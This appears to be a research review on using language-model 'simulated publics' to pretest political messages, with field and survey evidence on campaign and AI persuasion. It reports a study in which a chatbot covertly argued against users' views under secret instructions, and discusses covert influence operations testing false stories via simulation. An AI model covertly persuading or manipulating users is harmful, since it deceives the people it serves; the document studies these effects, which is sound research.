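# How much simulated audience testing adds to the power of persuasive messages

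## Message pretesting, simulated publics and the meaning of uplift

Message pretesting means measuring or predicting the effects of several draft messages before choosing which to send. Political campaigns have long done this with focus groups and, over the last decade, with randomised experiments on recruited respondents. A campaign can now do it more quickly with a simulated public, a set of language-model respondents that each answer in the character of a particular voter or consumer. The campaign tests every draft on these respondents and sends real people only the version that scores best.

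Researchers disagree about how much simulated testing adds to a message's persuasive power, because two lines of evidence seem to conflict. In *Large language models can predict results social science experiments* (2026), a team led by the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar found that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, predicted the results of many survey experiments well but overestimated the size of the effects. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Kalla and Broockman drew on 49 experiments in real campaigns, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on Americans' choices in general elections. Both findings can be true, because a simulator may be good at telling a stronger message from a weaker one even when neither has much effect on the people who receive it. The size of the gain therefore depends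 largely on which outcome is measured and what it is compared with.

### How a randomised message test works

Swayable, an American company, tests video advertisements for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses Swayable's complete archive of candidate ads from the 2018 and 2020 elections, which covers 146 experiments on 617 ads with more than 500,000 respondents. In each experiment, a campaign uploads several videos and Swayable recruits people online. Software randomly assigns each person to watch either one of the ads or a placebo, such as a public service announcement about texting while driving. Everyone then answers the same questions, such as how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to vote for Donald Trump. An ad's persuasive effect is the average answer among the people who watched it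 minus the average answer in the placebo (control) group.

Because people are assigned to videos at random, the groups start out alike in party, age and everything else, apart from small chance differences. Any gap in their answers afterwards must therefore come from the ad or from chance. This holds only if people stay to the end. If an ad annoys a candidate's opponents so much that they quit the survey, the people who remain will look persuaded even though nobody has changed their mind. In the 22 studies from 2020 for which Swayable could reconstruct full records, about 4 per cent of respondents left after seeing their video. The choice of video had a statistically significant effect on who finished in only one of those studies.

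Researchers usually give effects in percentage points. Hewitt and colleagues rescaled the 0–10 answers to 0–100, and on that scale the average ad in the 2020 presidential race moved vote choice by 0.8 points. If support was 50 in the placebo group, it was 50.8 among people who had seen the ad. That is also a rise of 1.6 per cent, so it matters whether a source means per cent or points. The average doesn't show how the change was spread among viewers. Every viewer may have become very slightly more supportive, or one in 125 may have moved from certain opposition to certain support while the rest didn't change.

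Effects this small are hard to detect. The 2020 presidential tests had about 717 respondents per ad. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way. Hewitt and colleagues narrowed the margin by adjusting for party, ideology and other traits respondents had reported beforehand, and they pooled hundreds of ads. A small test of a single ad will still often fail to distinguish an effect of 0.8 from zero.

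### Surveys and the field

The Swayable tests are survey experiments, in which recruited people see a message in a survey and answer questions immediately afterwards. In a field experiment, people encounter the message in ordinary life, and researchers measure the outcome separately. For example, a canvassing organisation might randomly choose which voters its staff will visit, and researchers later ask both groups whom they support.

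A message can have less effect in the field than in a survey for several reasons. People may ignore it or forget it before election day. They also hear the other side's arguments, and in a general election most of them already get what they want to know from the party label on the ballot. Some survey respondents may also give the answer they think the researcher wants. Hewitt and colleagues therefore expect their ads to have a much smaller effect in the field. Their conversion factor is about 100. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives an average effect of 1.51 points in the survey for the 2020 races below the presidency, against 0.015 points in the field.

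Dividing every effect by 100 preserves the order of the ads and their relative strength, so an ad that is 50% stronger than average in the survey stays 50% stronger than average on television. Hewitt and colleagues openly assume that effects shrink by the same factor and say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested this. The assumption could fail if the effect of the ad that wins an immediate test fades fastest. They do cite some support for it from earlier work, in which the messages that did best in surveys also tended to have the largest effects on behaviour. Testing it directly would mean comparing many ads in the field, and field experiments on television ads are so expensive that Kalla and Broockman's review of published work contained just one on candidate ads, which was too small to compare different ads. This lack of field evidence limits what is known about how much pretesting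 adds outside the laboratory.

### Simulating an audience and selecting a message

In a simulated test, language-model respondents replace recruited ones. A person or a language model writes a batch of candidate messages. Each model respondent has a profile and reacts to each message in character, usually with a rating or a stated intention. A program averages the reactions to each message and keeps the message with the highest average. The process may stop there or repeat for as many rounds as the user likes, with each winner as the starting point for the next batch.

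Kang (2025), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, gives this loop a formal description. Let w be a message and let L respondents, drawn at random from a panel, give it the ratings Z₁ to Z_L. In the simplest case the score is their mean:

score(w) = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_L) / L

The procedure that writes and revises the messages receives only this number. Kang proves that, if this is so and the score depends only on the message and not on how it was produced, replacing people with model respondents is equivalent, for the procedure, to replacing one population with another, New York with Jakarta in Kang's example. The proof does not show that the two populations agree, and Kang writes that one should not expect them to. A larger panel makes the score steadier, at almost no cost when the panel is simulated, but it does not bring the simulated population's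 opinions any closer to those of the people the messages are meant to persuade.

How closely a simulated public resembles the real one depends partly on how its members are made. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) sort simulated participants by their grounding in data. Digital twins copy particular individuals from detailed records. Synthetic populations match an electorate statistically, for example in age, income and past vote, without copying anyone. Ungrounded personas rest on little more than a short description and what the language model learned in training. Novelli told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that ungrounded personas have a weakness, because language models imitate average behaviour well and unusual people badly. This could matter a great deal for persuasion, since if an effect of 0.8 points comes from one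 unusual viewer in 125, a panel of typical voters may miss the only people the message moves.

*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) describes a commercial test for a music and wellbeing service that wanted to know which opening message would encourage young users to begin. The candidates stressed the science, took the tone of a warm companion, or opened with a check-in that asked how the user was. Two language models each simulated 1,000 trials per message with the same set of 1,000 young users, and both favoured the check-in. Compared with the science message, it raised trust by 0.252 and 0.230 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and intent to begin by 0.272 and 0.151. One of the models then repeated the exercise without individual profiles. The check-in message still won, but its advantage in trust shrank to 0.035 points, while the penalty for the warm-companion message grew from 0.093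 to 0.640. All of these reactions were simulated, and no real users took part.

*Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) tests what, if anything, the profiles contribute by comparing a panel of ten personas with a single generic reader on real headline experiments from the website Upworthy.

Users also differ in how they use the simulation's results. Some send the top-scoring message straight to the public. Others use the simulation to narrow the drafts to a few, then test those in a human experiment, an approach that Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call simulate-then-validate. With this approach, a poor simulator eliminates some good drafts, but the final choice still depends on how people respond.

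### Uplift compared with what?

Uplift is the difference between a method's persuasive effect and that of a stated alternative. The same simulated test can therefore have a large, small or negative uplift, depending on what the sender would otherwise have done. Suppose, for example, that a language model writes twenty drafts and a simulated public picks one that moves real people by 1.3 points.

| What the sender would otherwise have done | Effect of that message (invented) | Uplift from the simulated test |
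|---|---|---|
| Sent a staff member's draft, with no testing | 0.8 points | +0.5 |
| Sent one of the model's drafts, with no testing | 1.0 points | +0.3 |
| Let a consultant choose among the model's drafts | 1.1 points | +0.2 |
| Tested the model's drafts on people | 1.4 points | −0.1 |

Testing looks most valuable when compared with no testing, which is a natural comparison for a campaign that has never tested anything. Hewitt and colleagues simulated this comparison for ordinary tests on human respondents. They assumed that untested television advertising buys one vote per $200, so a $5 million budget yields 25,000 votes. If the campaign spent part of that budget on experiments and aired the best ad, it would gain another 15,197 votes. A campaign with $1 million would gain only 1,581 on top of 5,000, because it can afford to make and test fewer ads. These gains depend on the untested assumption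 about proportions, and they were estimated for tests on people. A simulated public that ranks ads less accurately would produce smaller gains, though it would also cost less.

Expert judgement may be a harder baseline for a simulator to beat, depending on whether it comes from one person or many. Hewitt and colleagues found that the ad features that scholars and consultants look for, such as tone or messenger, predicted success in one election but not in the next, which suggests that a lone consultant is easy to beat. But Ashokkumar's team found that GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. A campaign that already polls many forecasters may gain little from a simulator except time.

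On any one set of drafts, a simulated public can at best match a good test on people, because it is meant to predict what that test measures. It could do better by screening far more drafts than anyone could afford to show to respondents.

The easiest mistake in these experiments is to credit audience testing with gains that come from the AI's writing. In the invented example, the chosen message beats the staff draft by 0.5 points, but 0.2 of those points come from the model's writing. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports that language models can write persuasive policy messages without any audience to practise on. To isolate what selection adds, an experiment needs a group of people who receive a draft picked at random from the same batch. According to the same study, people often like the messages that persuade them, but making a message more likeable does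 not necessarily change more attitudes, so selecting by ratings can mislead.

### Stronger messages, cheaper tests and hidden tests

So far uplift has meant a larger effect per person. A percentage uplift can sound impressive even when the underlying effect is small. An average field effect of 0.015 percentage points is 150 votes per million viewers. If selection makes the ad 30 per cent stronger, the campaign gains another 45 votes per million. That is worth having in a close race with tens of millions of viewings, but it doesn't change the result of most races.

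A simulated public may also do the same job for less money. Hewitt and colleagues put the price of a human test at $2.50 per respondent, so a test with 717 respondents costs about $1,800 per ad. Making a video ad costs about $15,000, so simulation removes the smaller of the two expenses. At $200 per vote, the $1,800 saved would buy nine votes. For short written messages, respondents are nearly the whole expense, because a language model can write thousands of messages for very little money. Simulation can also save time, since it needs no recruitment and a field experiment can take months to arrange.

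*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses the value of a simulator's answers as the number of real respondents they could replace. That value rose when the model was also given real answers to other questions from the same survey. On questions not closely related to any of those, it rose by 28 to 41 per cent for the four models that gained most. Simulated and human respondents can thus complement each other. However, the questions were about what the public thinks, and a simulator that predicts this well may not predict how a message will change it.

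Finally, a simulated public lets people test what they could not test openly. Researchers can use one to study groups that are hard to recruit, or to try designs too risky to use on real people; Hullman and colleagues mention versions of the Stanford prison experiment. A covert influence operation can use one to test a false story in secret. Testing the story on a few thousand real citizens of the target country would mean showing it to them, and probably hiring a firm that keeps records. Such records can reach outsiders. Swayable's clients, who had nothing illicit to hide, signed agreements under which their complete test results later went to academics, without the clients' names.

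For such a sender the realistic alternative is no testing at all, so even a mediocre simulator could bring some uplift. But confidence in a simulator comes from comparing its answers with those of real people in a similar case, and Hullman and colleagues stress that agreement in one setting does not guarantee agreement in the next. Because a secret operation cannot question its audience, it cannot find out before sending a message whether the one chosen through simulation is any good.

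## Field experiments on real campaigns

In most field experiments on campaign persuasion, researchers arrange for a real campaign to withhold its letters, visits or advertisements from a randomly chosen part of its audience. Nearly all of these experiments predate campaign messages written by language models, so they give the baseline that any AI method must improve on.

### Forty-nine trials of campaign contact

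Kalla and Broockman tried to collect every public study that credibly isolated the effect of campaign contact on Americans' choice of candidate. Most were randomised trials. Real campaigns decided whom to contact and what to tell them, using mail, phone calls, leaflets, television, online ads or door-to-door canvassing. Kalla and Broockman converted the results to percentage points of vote share. Where they could, they calculated the effect on the people the campaign actually reached rather than on everyone on its list.

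The 40 existing studies show an average effect of about zero for contact in the last two months before a general election. Kalla and Broockman's best guess from these studies is that contact persuades one voter in 800, and they think the evidence allows for at most one in 175. A campaign that reached a million people would gain 1,250 votes at the first rate and about 5,700 at the second.

The existing evidence on personal contact was particularly thin, so Kalla and Broockman added nine studies with Working America, a canvassing organisation linked to the American trade union federation. The organisation first recruited voters by mail into what looked like an ordinary opinion survey, with dozens of questions on many subjects. Canvassers then visited these voters with either a persuasive script or an unrelated placebo script, and everyone who had answered the door received a follow-up survey.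 Because the survey seemed unrelated to the visit, respondents had little reason to give answers that would please a canvasser. In the experiments measured within two months of the 2016 election, the estimated effect of the visits on support for the endorsed candidates was about minus a quarter of a percentage point, with a margin of error of roughly 2 points.

Kalla and Broockman combined old and new studies and estimated the effect of personal contact close to an election at 0.58 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). For mail, leaflets, television and online ads, they estimated 0.28 points (−0.27 to 0.83). Poor canvassing does not explain the result, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate in a Philadelphia mayoral primary by about 11 points and raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly 2 points in the same general election.

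These intervals are wide compared with the effects at issue. Both are consistent with a true effect of half a point, and the 0.015 points that Hewitt and colleagues expect from one viewing of an average ad is far too small for any of these trials to detect. "Zero" here means an effect too small to distinguish from nothing. It doesn't show that nobody changes their vote.

### How quickly the effect of an advertisement fades

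The best-known television trial took place in Texas in January 2006, during Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign. The political scientists Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw randomly chose when Perry's ads would start and how heavily they would run in 18 of the state's media markets, the areas that share the same local stations. Every day, interviewers questioned a new random sample of voters in each market without mentioning the ads.

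J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports in its summary *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* that the heaviest volume of advertising improved Perry's standing by 6 points. The ads' average effect was 4.73 points in the weeks they aired and −0.17 points in the week after. Radio ads had no significant effect. The heaviest volume cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each voter who shifted towards him, but those voters had shifted back before the March primary.

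Kalla and Broockman compare this trial with three others that measured persuasion more than once. The figures are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The margin of error is about twice the standard error.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas governor, television | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
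| State legislature, mail | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Ohio Senate, canvassing | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| Washington state legislature, canvassing | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | not measured |

The estimated effect shrinks over time in every row, though the later measurements are imprecise. In the mail trial, the later interval still includes the original 3 points, and in Ohio its upper end is nearly 6. The evidence of decay is strongest in Texas, where the upper end of the later interval is about 2.5 points, less than half the original effect.

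Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that early contact reaches people before they have made up their minds based on news coverage and the party label. If this is right, part of the gap between survey and field results comes from timing. Survey experiments usually take place outside a live campaign and measure opinions right away, as in the table's first column of results.

### Digital advertising on a large scale

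Campaign professionals object that the dose in trials like these is too small. The pollster Mark Mellman compared them to feeding one group a single potato chip and then checking for changes in their health. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) addressed this objection by testing a whole campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months of 2020 on 536 social media ads meant to turn voters in five battleground states against Donald Trump and towards Joe Biden. It withheld the ads from a randomly chosen control group. The analysis covers 1,711,547 people in the treatment group and 287,735 in the control group. People in the treatment group whom Facebook could match to an account saw an Acronym ad 754 times on average.

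Aggarwal and colleagues checked official turnout records and found that the campaign changed turnout by −0.06 points, with a standard error of 0.12. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people whom a statistical model classed as leaning to Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning to Trump. The difference of 0.7 points is only just statistically significant (p = 0.036). The researchers had planned to divide people by party registration but switched to the modelled scores when registration turned out to be missing for 72 per cent of them. They made the change after seeing early-voting data but before seeing final turnout.

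In *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'* (2025), Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues reproduced these results from the original data. They also found larger and statistically significant effects, including on average turnout, with a causal forest, a machine-learning method. They attribute the difference to the method and do not think it undermines the original findings.

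In the Acronym trial, Facebook matched only about 60 per cent of the treatment group, so the effect on people who saw the ads was probably somewhat larger than the published figures. More importantly for judging persuasion, the trial relied on turnout records, which show who voted but not for whom. A Trump supporter whom the ads persuaded to vote for Biden would look the same in those records as one who voted but ignored the ads. Acronym did test its ads, and the supplement to *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* has a section on its testing programme.

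In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 election. Their samples included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. They detected no effect on turnout, candidate favourability, political knowledge or polarisation. But the presidential ads they removed went mostly to each party's own supporters, and the most common kind was fundraising appeals, which have little chance of converting opponents even when their wording is well tested.

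According to a Cato Institute research brief on the study, an extra $1,000 of advertising for a party produced at most 30 net votes and at most $2,208 in contributions, and the true figures could be zero. At the upper limit, a net vote would cost about $33, so ads with almost no visible effect on the electorate might still be worth buying.

High engagement doesn't guarantee an effect either. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three randomised trials of ads encouraging under-registered groups to register to vote. The ads reached many people and drew relatively high engagement, but registrations did not rise. A campaign could therefore train a simulated audience to predict clicks accurately and still gain no votes.

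### The price of a vote on television

Hewitt and colleagues assume that untested television advertising gains one vote for every $200 spent. They base this on research into election returns, not on a randomised trial. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) covers contests from 2000 to 2018 for offices from the presidency to state treasurer. Campaigns buy more ads where they expect a close race, so simply comparing places with many ads to places with few would be misleading.

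Sides and colleagues dealt with this problem in two ways. In a difference-in-differences analysis, they followed the same places over several elections to test whether a candidate's vote grew most where the candidate's advertising advantage grew most. In a border analysis, they compared neighbouring counties on either side of a media-market boundary. Stations sell airtime by market, so adjoining counties with similar voters may see very different numbers of ads. Both methods still assume that nothing else affecting votes changed along with the advertising.

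According to HowStuffWorks' *Do Campaign TV Ads Really Change Voters' Minds?*, the research implies that a campaign gains about 0.2 points of the vote for every 1,000 ads it runs beyond its opponent's total. The cost per vote then depends on the size of the electorate and the price of airtime. In an invented market with a million voters and a price of $400 per showing, 1,000 extra ads would cost $400,000 and gain 2,000 votes, or $200 a vote. The Cato Institute brief gives a similar figure for television of 6 votes per $1,000, or about $167 a vote. The cost also depends on whether a voter who changes sides counts as one vote or two, since the switch adds a vote for the campaign and takes one from its opponent.

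A cost of $200 per vote is compatible with Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero effect. If a million viewings yield 150 votes, $200 per vote works out to three cents a viewing. No field experiment on record could detect an effect that small, yet a large budget would still buy thousands of votes. The Texas ads look forty times cheaper, at under $5 a voter, mainly because that money bought a change of opinion that lasted about a week, rather than a vote.

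### Where campaigns persuade more

Sides and colleagues found that advertising had much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races. Voters know less about a candidate for state treasurer than about a presidential nominee, so an ad is more likely to tell them something new.

Effects are also larger when the ballot offers no party label. Kalla and Broockman found clear persuasive effects in primaries, where all the candidates belong to one party, and in referendums on particular measures. Most of those contests were competitive, so competition alone cannot be what eliminates persuasion in general elections. In one of their own trials, in North Carolina, canvassers left leaflets at the same homes about a partisan race for governor and a nonpartisan race for the state Supreme Court. The leaflets moved support by about 9 points in the court race and by 3.5 points in the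 governor's race, where the effect was not statistically significant. In the Philadelphia primary, the 11-point effect was still about 9 points in the last week of the campaign, although by then the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Issue ads may benefit in the same way. Political Science Now's *Interest Groups and TV Ads* reports Kalla and Broockman's argument that partisans resist an ad less when it has no party label, though its effect may also decline.

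The exceptions in partisan general elections involved unusual candidates and a lot of work to find the right voters. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who agreed with it, many of whom did not know that the Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. The letter moved votes by 3.9 points (interval 1.2 to 6.6). In North Carolina in 2016, the leaflet about the governor attacked a law on which toilets transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to respond well to it and white voters badly. Working America had not foreseen this and changed its list of targets after seeing the results.

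In a summary for practitioners, *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, Kalla and Broockman report that targeting based on early experiments gained 5.6 extra votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 per 100 in a Senate race elsewhere. They are more cautious in their journal article, where they warn that the exceptions may be statistical flukes. The later measurements also came from comparisons over time rather than random assignment. If the gains are real, they are the best field evidence that testing on people can produce votes where untested contact fails, but they came at least as much from learning whom to approach as from choosing better words.

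The messenger can also matter more than the wording. Northeastern University reports a trial in which text messages raised turnout in the 2018 midterm elections by 0.25 percentage points. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects* analyses an app that let people text their own friends, and estimates that it raised turnout by 8.3 points among those reached. The interval around that estimate is wide, with a lower bound of 1.2 points, and getting a supporter to vote is easier than converting an opponent. Novelty seems to help as well. Vote Forward, an organisation that sends letters to voters, reports in *2025 Results* that its letters still raised turnout but worked best on people who had not recently received one, or when the message was new. A cheap supply of new messages would be useful to such an organisation even if no single message were stronger.

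### AI as the messenger

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla came closest to a field experiment on AI persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). They built a chatbot service resembling ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular cash payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income inside a survey.

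The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval from zero to 0.069, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When answers on whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month were treated as yes-or-no votes, the campaign's effect was 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero, and the conversation's was 21 points.

Much of the difference arose because participants seldom encountered the covert message. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it connects with everyday talk about jobs and money, and they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the treatment group had seen it mentioned even once. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to every participant's home page, and the share rose to 60 per cent. Even so, the chatbot raised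 the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations.

The covert argument's rarity only partly explains its small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that it moved the people who did receive it by 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark is also a weak treatment. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

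The tenfold gap is therefore not a general rate for converting survey effects into field effects. The field effect came from a hint and was measured at the end of eight weeks, while the survey effect came from an argument and was measured minutes after a conversation. An earlier test on the same platform suggests that some AI persuasion lasts. Participants paid to discuss social media with a chatbot biased in its favour moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The effect faded more slowly than in Texas, but it concerned an issue rather than a choice between candidates. Velez and colleagues also kept their instructions mild and did not train the model to persuade, so a determined company might achieve more, but opinions on a polarised issue would probably have been harder to shift.

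Campaigns already use AI to hold conversations with voters by text message, but the public figures cover reach, not votes. One group told Wisconsin Public Radio that its virtual assistant had texted more than 1.1 million voters in a 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court race and that over 10,000, about 1 per cent, had replied. Even if every reply led to a conversation as effective as the open one in Velez and colleagues' survey, which had a 21-point effect, the average effect across everyone texted would be about 0.2 points, roughly the same as for other campaign contact.

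### From small effects to harmless ones

Campaign persuasion may still matter in close elections. Trump won Wisconsin by about 0.7 points in 2016, and Biden won it by about the same in 2020, according to HowStuffWorks. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes. If the losing campaign had reached the whole electorate and persuaded one voter in 800, Kalla and Broockman's best guess, the margin would have moved by 0.25 points, too little to change the result. At one in 175, their most optimistic figure, it would have moved by 1.1 points, enough to change the winner. The field evidence does not rule out either rate. Velez and colleagues also warn that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

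When ads have only a small effect on each person, a campaign's budget limits their total effect. Aggarwal and colleagues consider it implausible that the $150,000 Russia spent on Facebook ads in 2016 changed turnout enough to decide the presidency. At the $4.46 per voter that Acronym spent, $150,000 covers about 34,000 people. If those people had responded as strongly as Acronym's Biden and Trump leaners did, the ads would have changed whether roughly 120 of them voted. Writing and testing messages with AI lowers production costs, but the sender still has to pay for an audience or get one some other way.

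A small average effect can also hide larger effects on particular groups, as it did with the North Carolina leaflet. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Racially-targeted voter suppression ads likely decreased 2016 election turnout* reports research on ads that targeted people by race and discouraged them from voting. Discouraging people from voting harms them even if it doesn't change who wins.

Kalla and Broockman point out that rival campaigns cancelling each other out cannot explain the small effects they found, because an opponent who does not know which voters are in the control group cannot aim a reply only at the treated voters. Rival campaigns can still offset each other's effect on the election result. The television estimate of 0.2 points applies to running 1,000 more ads than the opponent, so if both sides buy another 1,000, neither gains. The same would happen if both sides adopted equally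 good simulated testing. A campaign that was the only one using the method, or a covert operation that nobody answered, would keep the whole gain.

The hardest objection to answer is that these trials measure the effect of advertising added to everything voters already see. Even Acronym's 754 showings per person were a small part of the total. *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* puts the organisation's share of Facebook spending on federal races at 0.68 per cent. Allcott and colleagues removed all political ads, but only from two platforms and only for six weeks, while television and news coverage continued. Kalla and Broockman can partly answer the objection, since most voters in their canvassing trials had received no other persuasive visit and the visits still had no effect. They accept, however, that many effects too small to detect individually could add up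 over a whole campaign. They suggest testing this by having a party choose at random which legislative districts receive its full campaign and then comparing the results.

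## Laboratory and survey studies of AI persuasion

People who have just read a language model's argument, or discussed one with it, move towards its position by roughly 3 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model, the issue and how researchers score the answers. In field trials, the average effect of campaign contact in a general election is below one point. Part of this gap arises because the experiments make different comparisons. A model may be more persuasive than no message but no more persuasive than an ordinary campaign advertisement. Even when it is more persuasive than the advertisement, giving it information about its audience may not increase its effect.

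### AI against no message

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 argued against the existing views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on the place of teachers' personal politics in the classroom. Some participants read one message, either generic or tailored to what they had said about themselves. Others exchanged six turns with the model, which either argued its case or conducted a motivational interview, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. Compared with the control groups, these treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points within the same survey, except for the motivational interview on immigration, which had no clear effect on attitudes. The treatments also made people more willing, by a similar amount, to vote for a candidate who held the position the model had argued for.

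Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found larger effects with a newer model. In December 2024 they randomly assigned 5,198 people to watch an unrelated video, watch a three-minute video of a teacher, or talk with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teacher and the chatbot both argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Immediately afterwards, support for this policy was about 13 points higher among people who had talked with the chatbot than among those who had watched the unrelated video. Five weeks later, among the 3,412 people who returned, the gap was about 5 points. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or a human.

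Some of the difference between 3 points and 13 comes from scoring. Argyle and colleagues averaged how far people moved along a scale. The 13-point figure counts supporters, so a person who moves from indifference to mild agreement is scored as a full convert. When Chen and colleagues averaged three immigration questions instead, the chatbot's effect was 0.363 points on a five-point scale, or about 9 per cent of the scale's range.

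Most of the best-known experiments exposed every group to persuasion. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, recruited voters before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants chose the issue (or, for some Americans, the personal quality) that mattered most to them, wrote about it, and then had a short conversation with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The comparison group talked to a model that argued for the other candidate. The main reported effect is therefore the difference between two groups that the models tried to persuade in opposite directions.

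Among 2,306 Americans, the gap between the audiences of opposing chatbots was 2.9 points on a 100-point scale of preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. In Canada and Poland, the gap was about 10 points with the standard version of the chatbot, but each chatbot moved its own audience by only about 5 points. A party that deploys one chatbot should therefore expect a shift closer to 5 points than 10, though the 5-point figure is a before-and-after change with no untreated group for comparison.

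Lin and colleagues included a control chatbot in a smaller experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents of the measure who talked to a chatbot arguing for it ended up 14.8 points more supportive than those who talked to the control. This comparison included only 99 people, so the interval is wide, from 6.0 to 23.7 points. Still, the measure was unfamiliar and had no party label, so a large effect fits the results of the field trials, where campaigns persuaded more people in referendums than in partisan races.

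### AI against human persuaders and advertisements

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found seven studies that directly compared language models with human persuaders. Together the studies had 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, with a correction for small samples. The pooled value was 0.02 in favour of the models (interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is effectively no difference.

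That average combines very different comparisons. The human persuaders included paid participants in a quiz, writers of health messages and makers of propaganda. Nearly half of the participants came from the experiments by Chen and colleagues, where a video served as the human comparison. About three-quarters of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling noise. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain this variation by the type of model, the subject and the format, and in their combined analysis conversations did better than single messages. But they fitted five predictors to twelve results, and they warn that the fit may be spurious. Their search ended in May 2025, so the newest model it covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

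Chen and colleagues had tested that model on 5,267 people and found it no more persuasive than real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Later models were more persuasive than the ads. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports a first experiment, run in August 2025 with 12,988 people and four models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On immigration, the models raised support by 20.3 points on average, and a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The margins of error are about 2 points for the models and 2.5 for the video, so chance does not explain the difference.

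The minimum-wage result is less reliable. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the ad, so the researchers used the ad's effect from their 2025 experiment, which was 9.7 points. Reweighting the earlier sample to resemble the new one reduced that effect to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the models. The models had the larger effect either way, but the adjustment roughly doubled their lead.

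It is also unclear how much of the improvement since the 2025 paper comes from better models. The chatbot typically wrote 281 words per conversation in the experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 614 in the August 2025 experiment. A 60-second ad fits perhaps 150 spoken words, so participants who talked to a chatbot got much more argument than those who watched the video. A second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 with 6,157 people. Their effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok to 18.7 for Claude, no higher than the August results, although this time every participant had started out disagreeing with the chatbot. In both experiments, the researchers measured outcomes immediately and did no follow-up.

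Half of the chatbots in the benchmark had instructions to rely on information, a strategy that had done best of eight in earlier tests. In November, these instructions raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. A campaign that followed the published advice with GPT-5 could have lost nearly half of its chatbot's effect, at least as measured in a survey. Each combination of model and instructions therefore needs its own test, and a simulated public would be a cheap place to start if its responses predicted which combinations work well.

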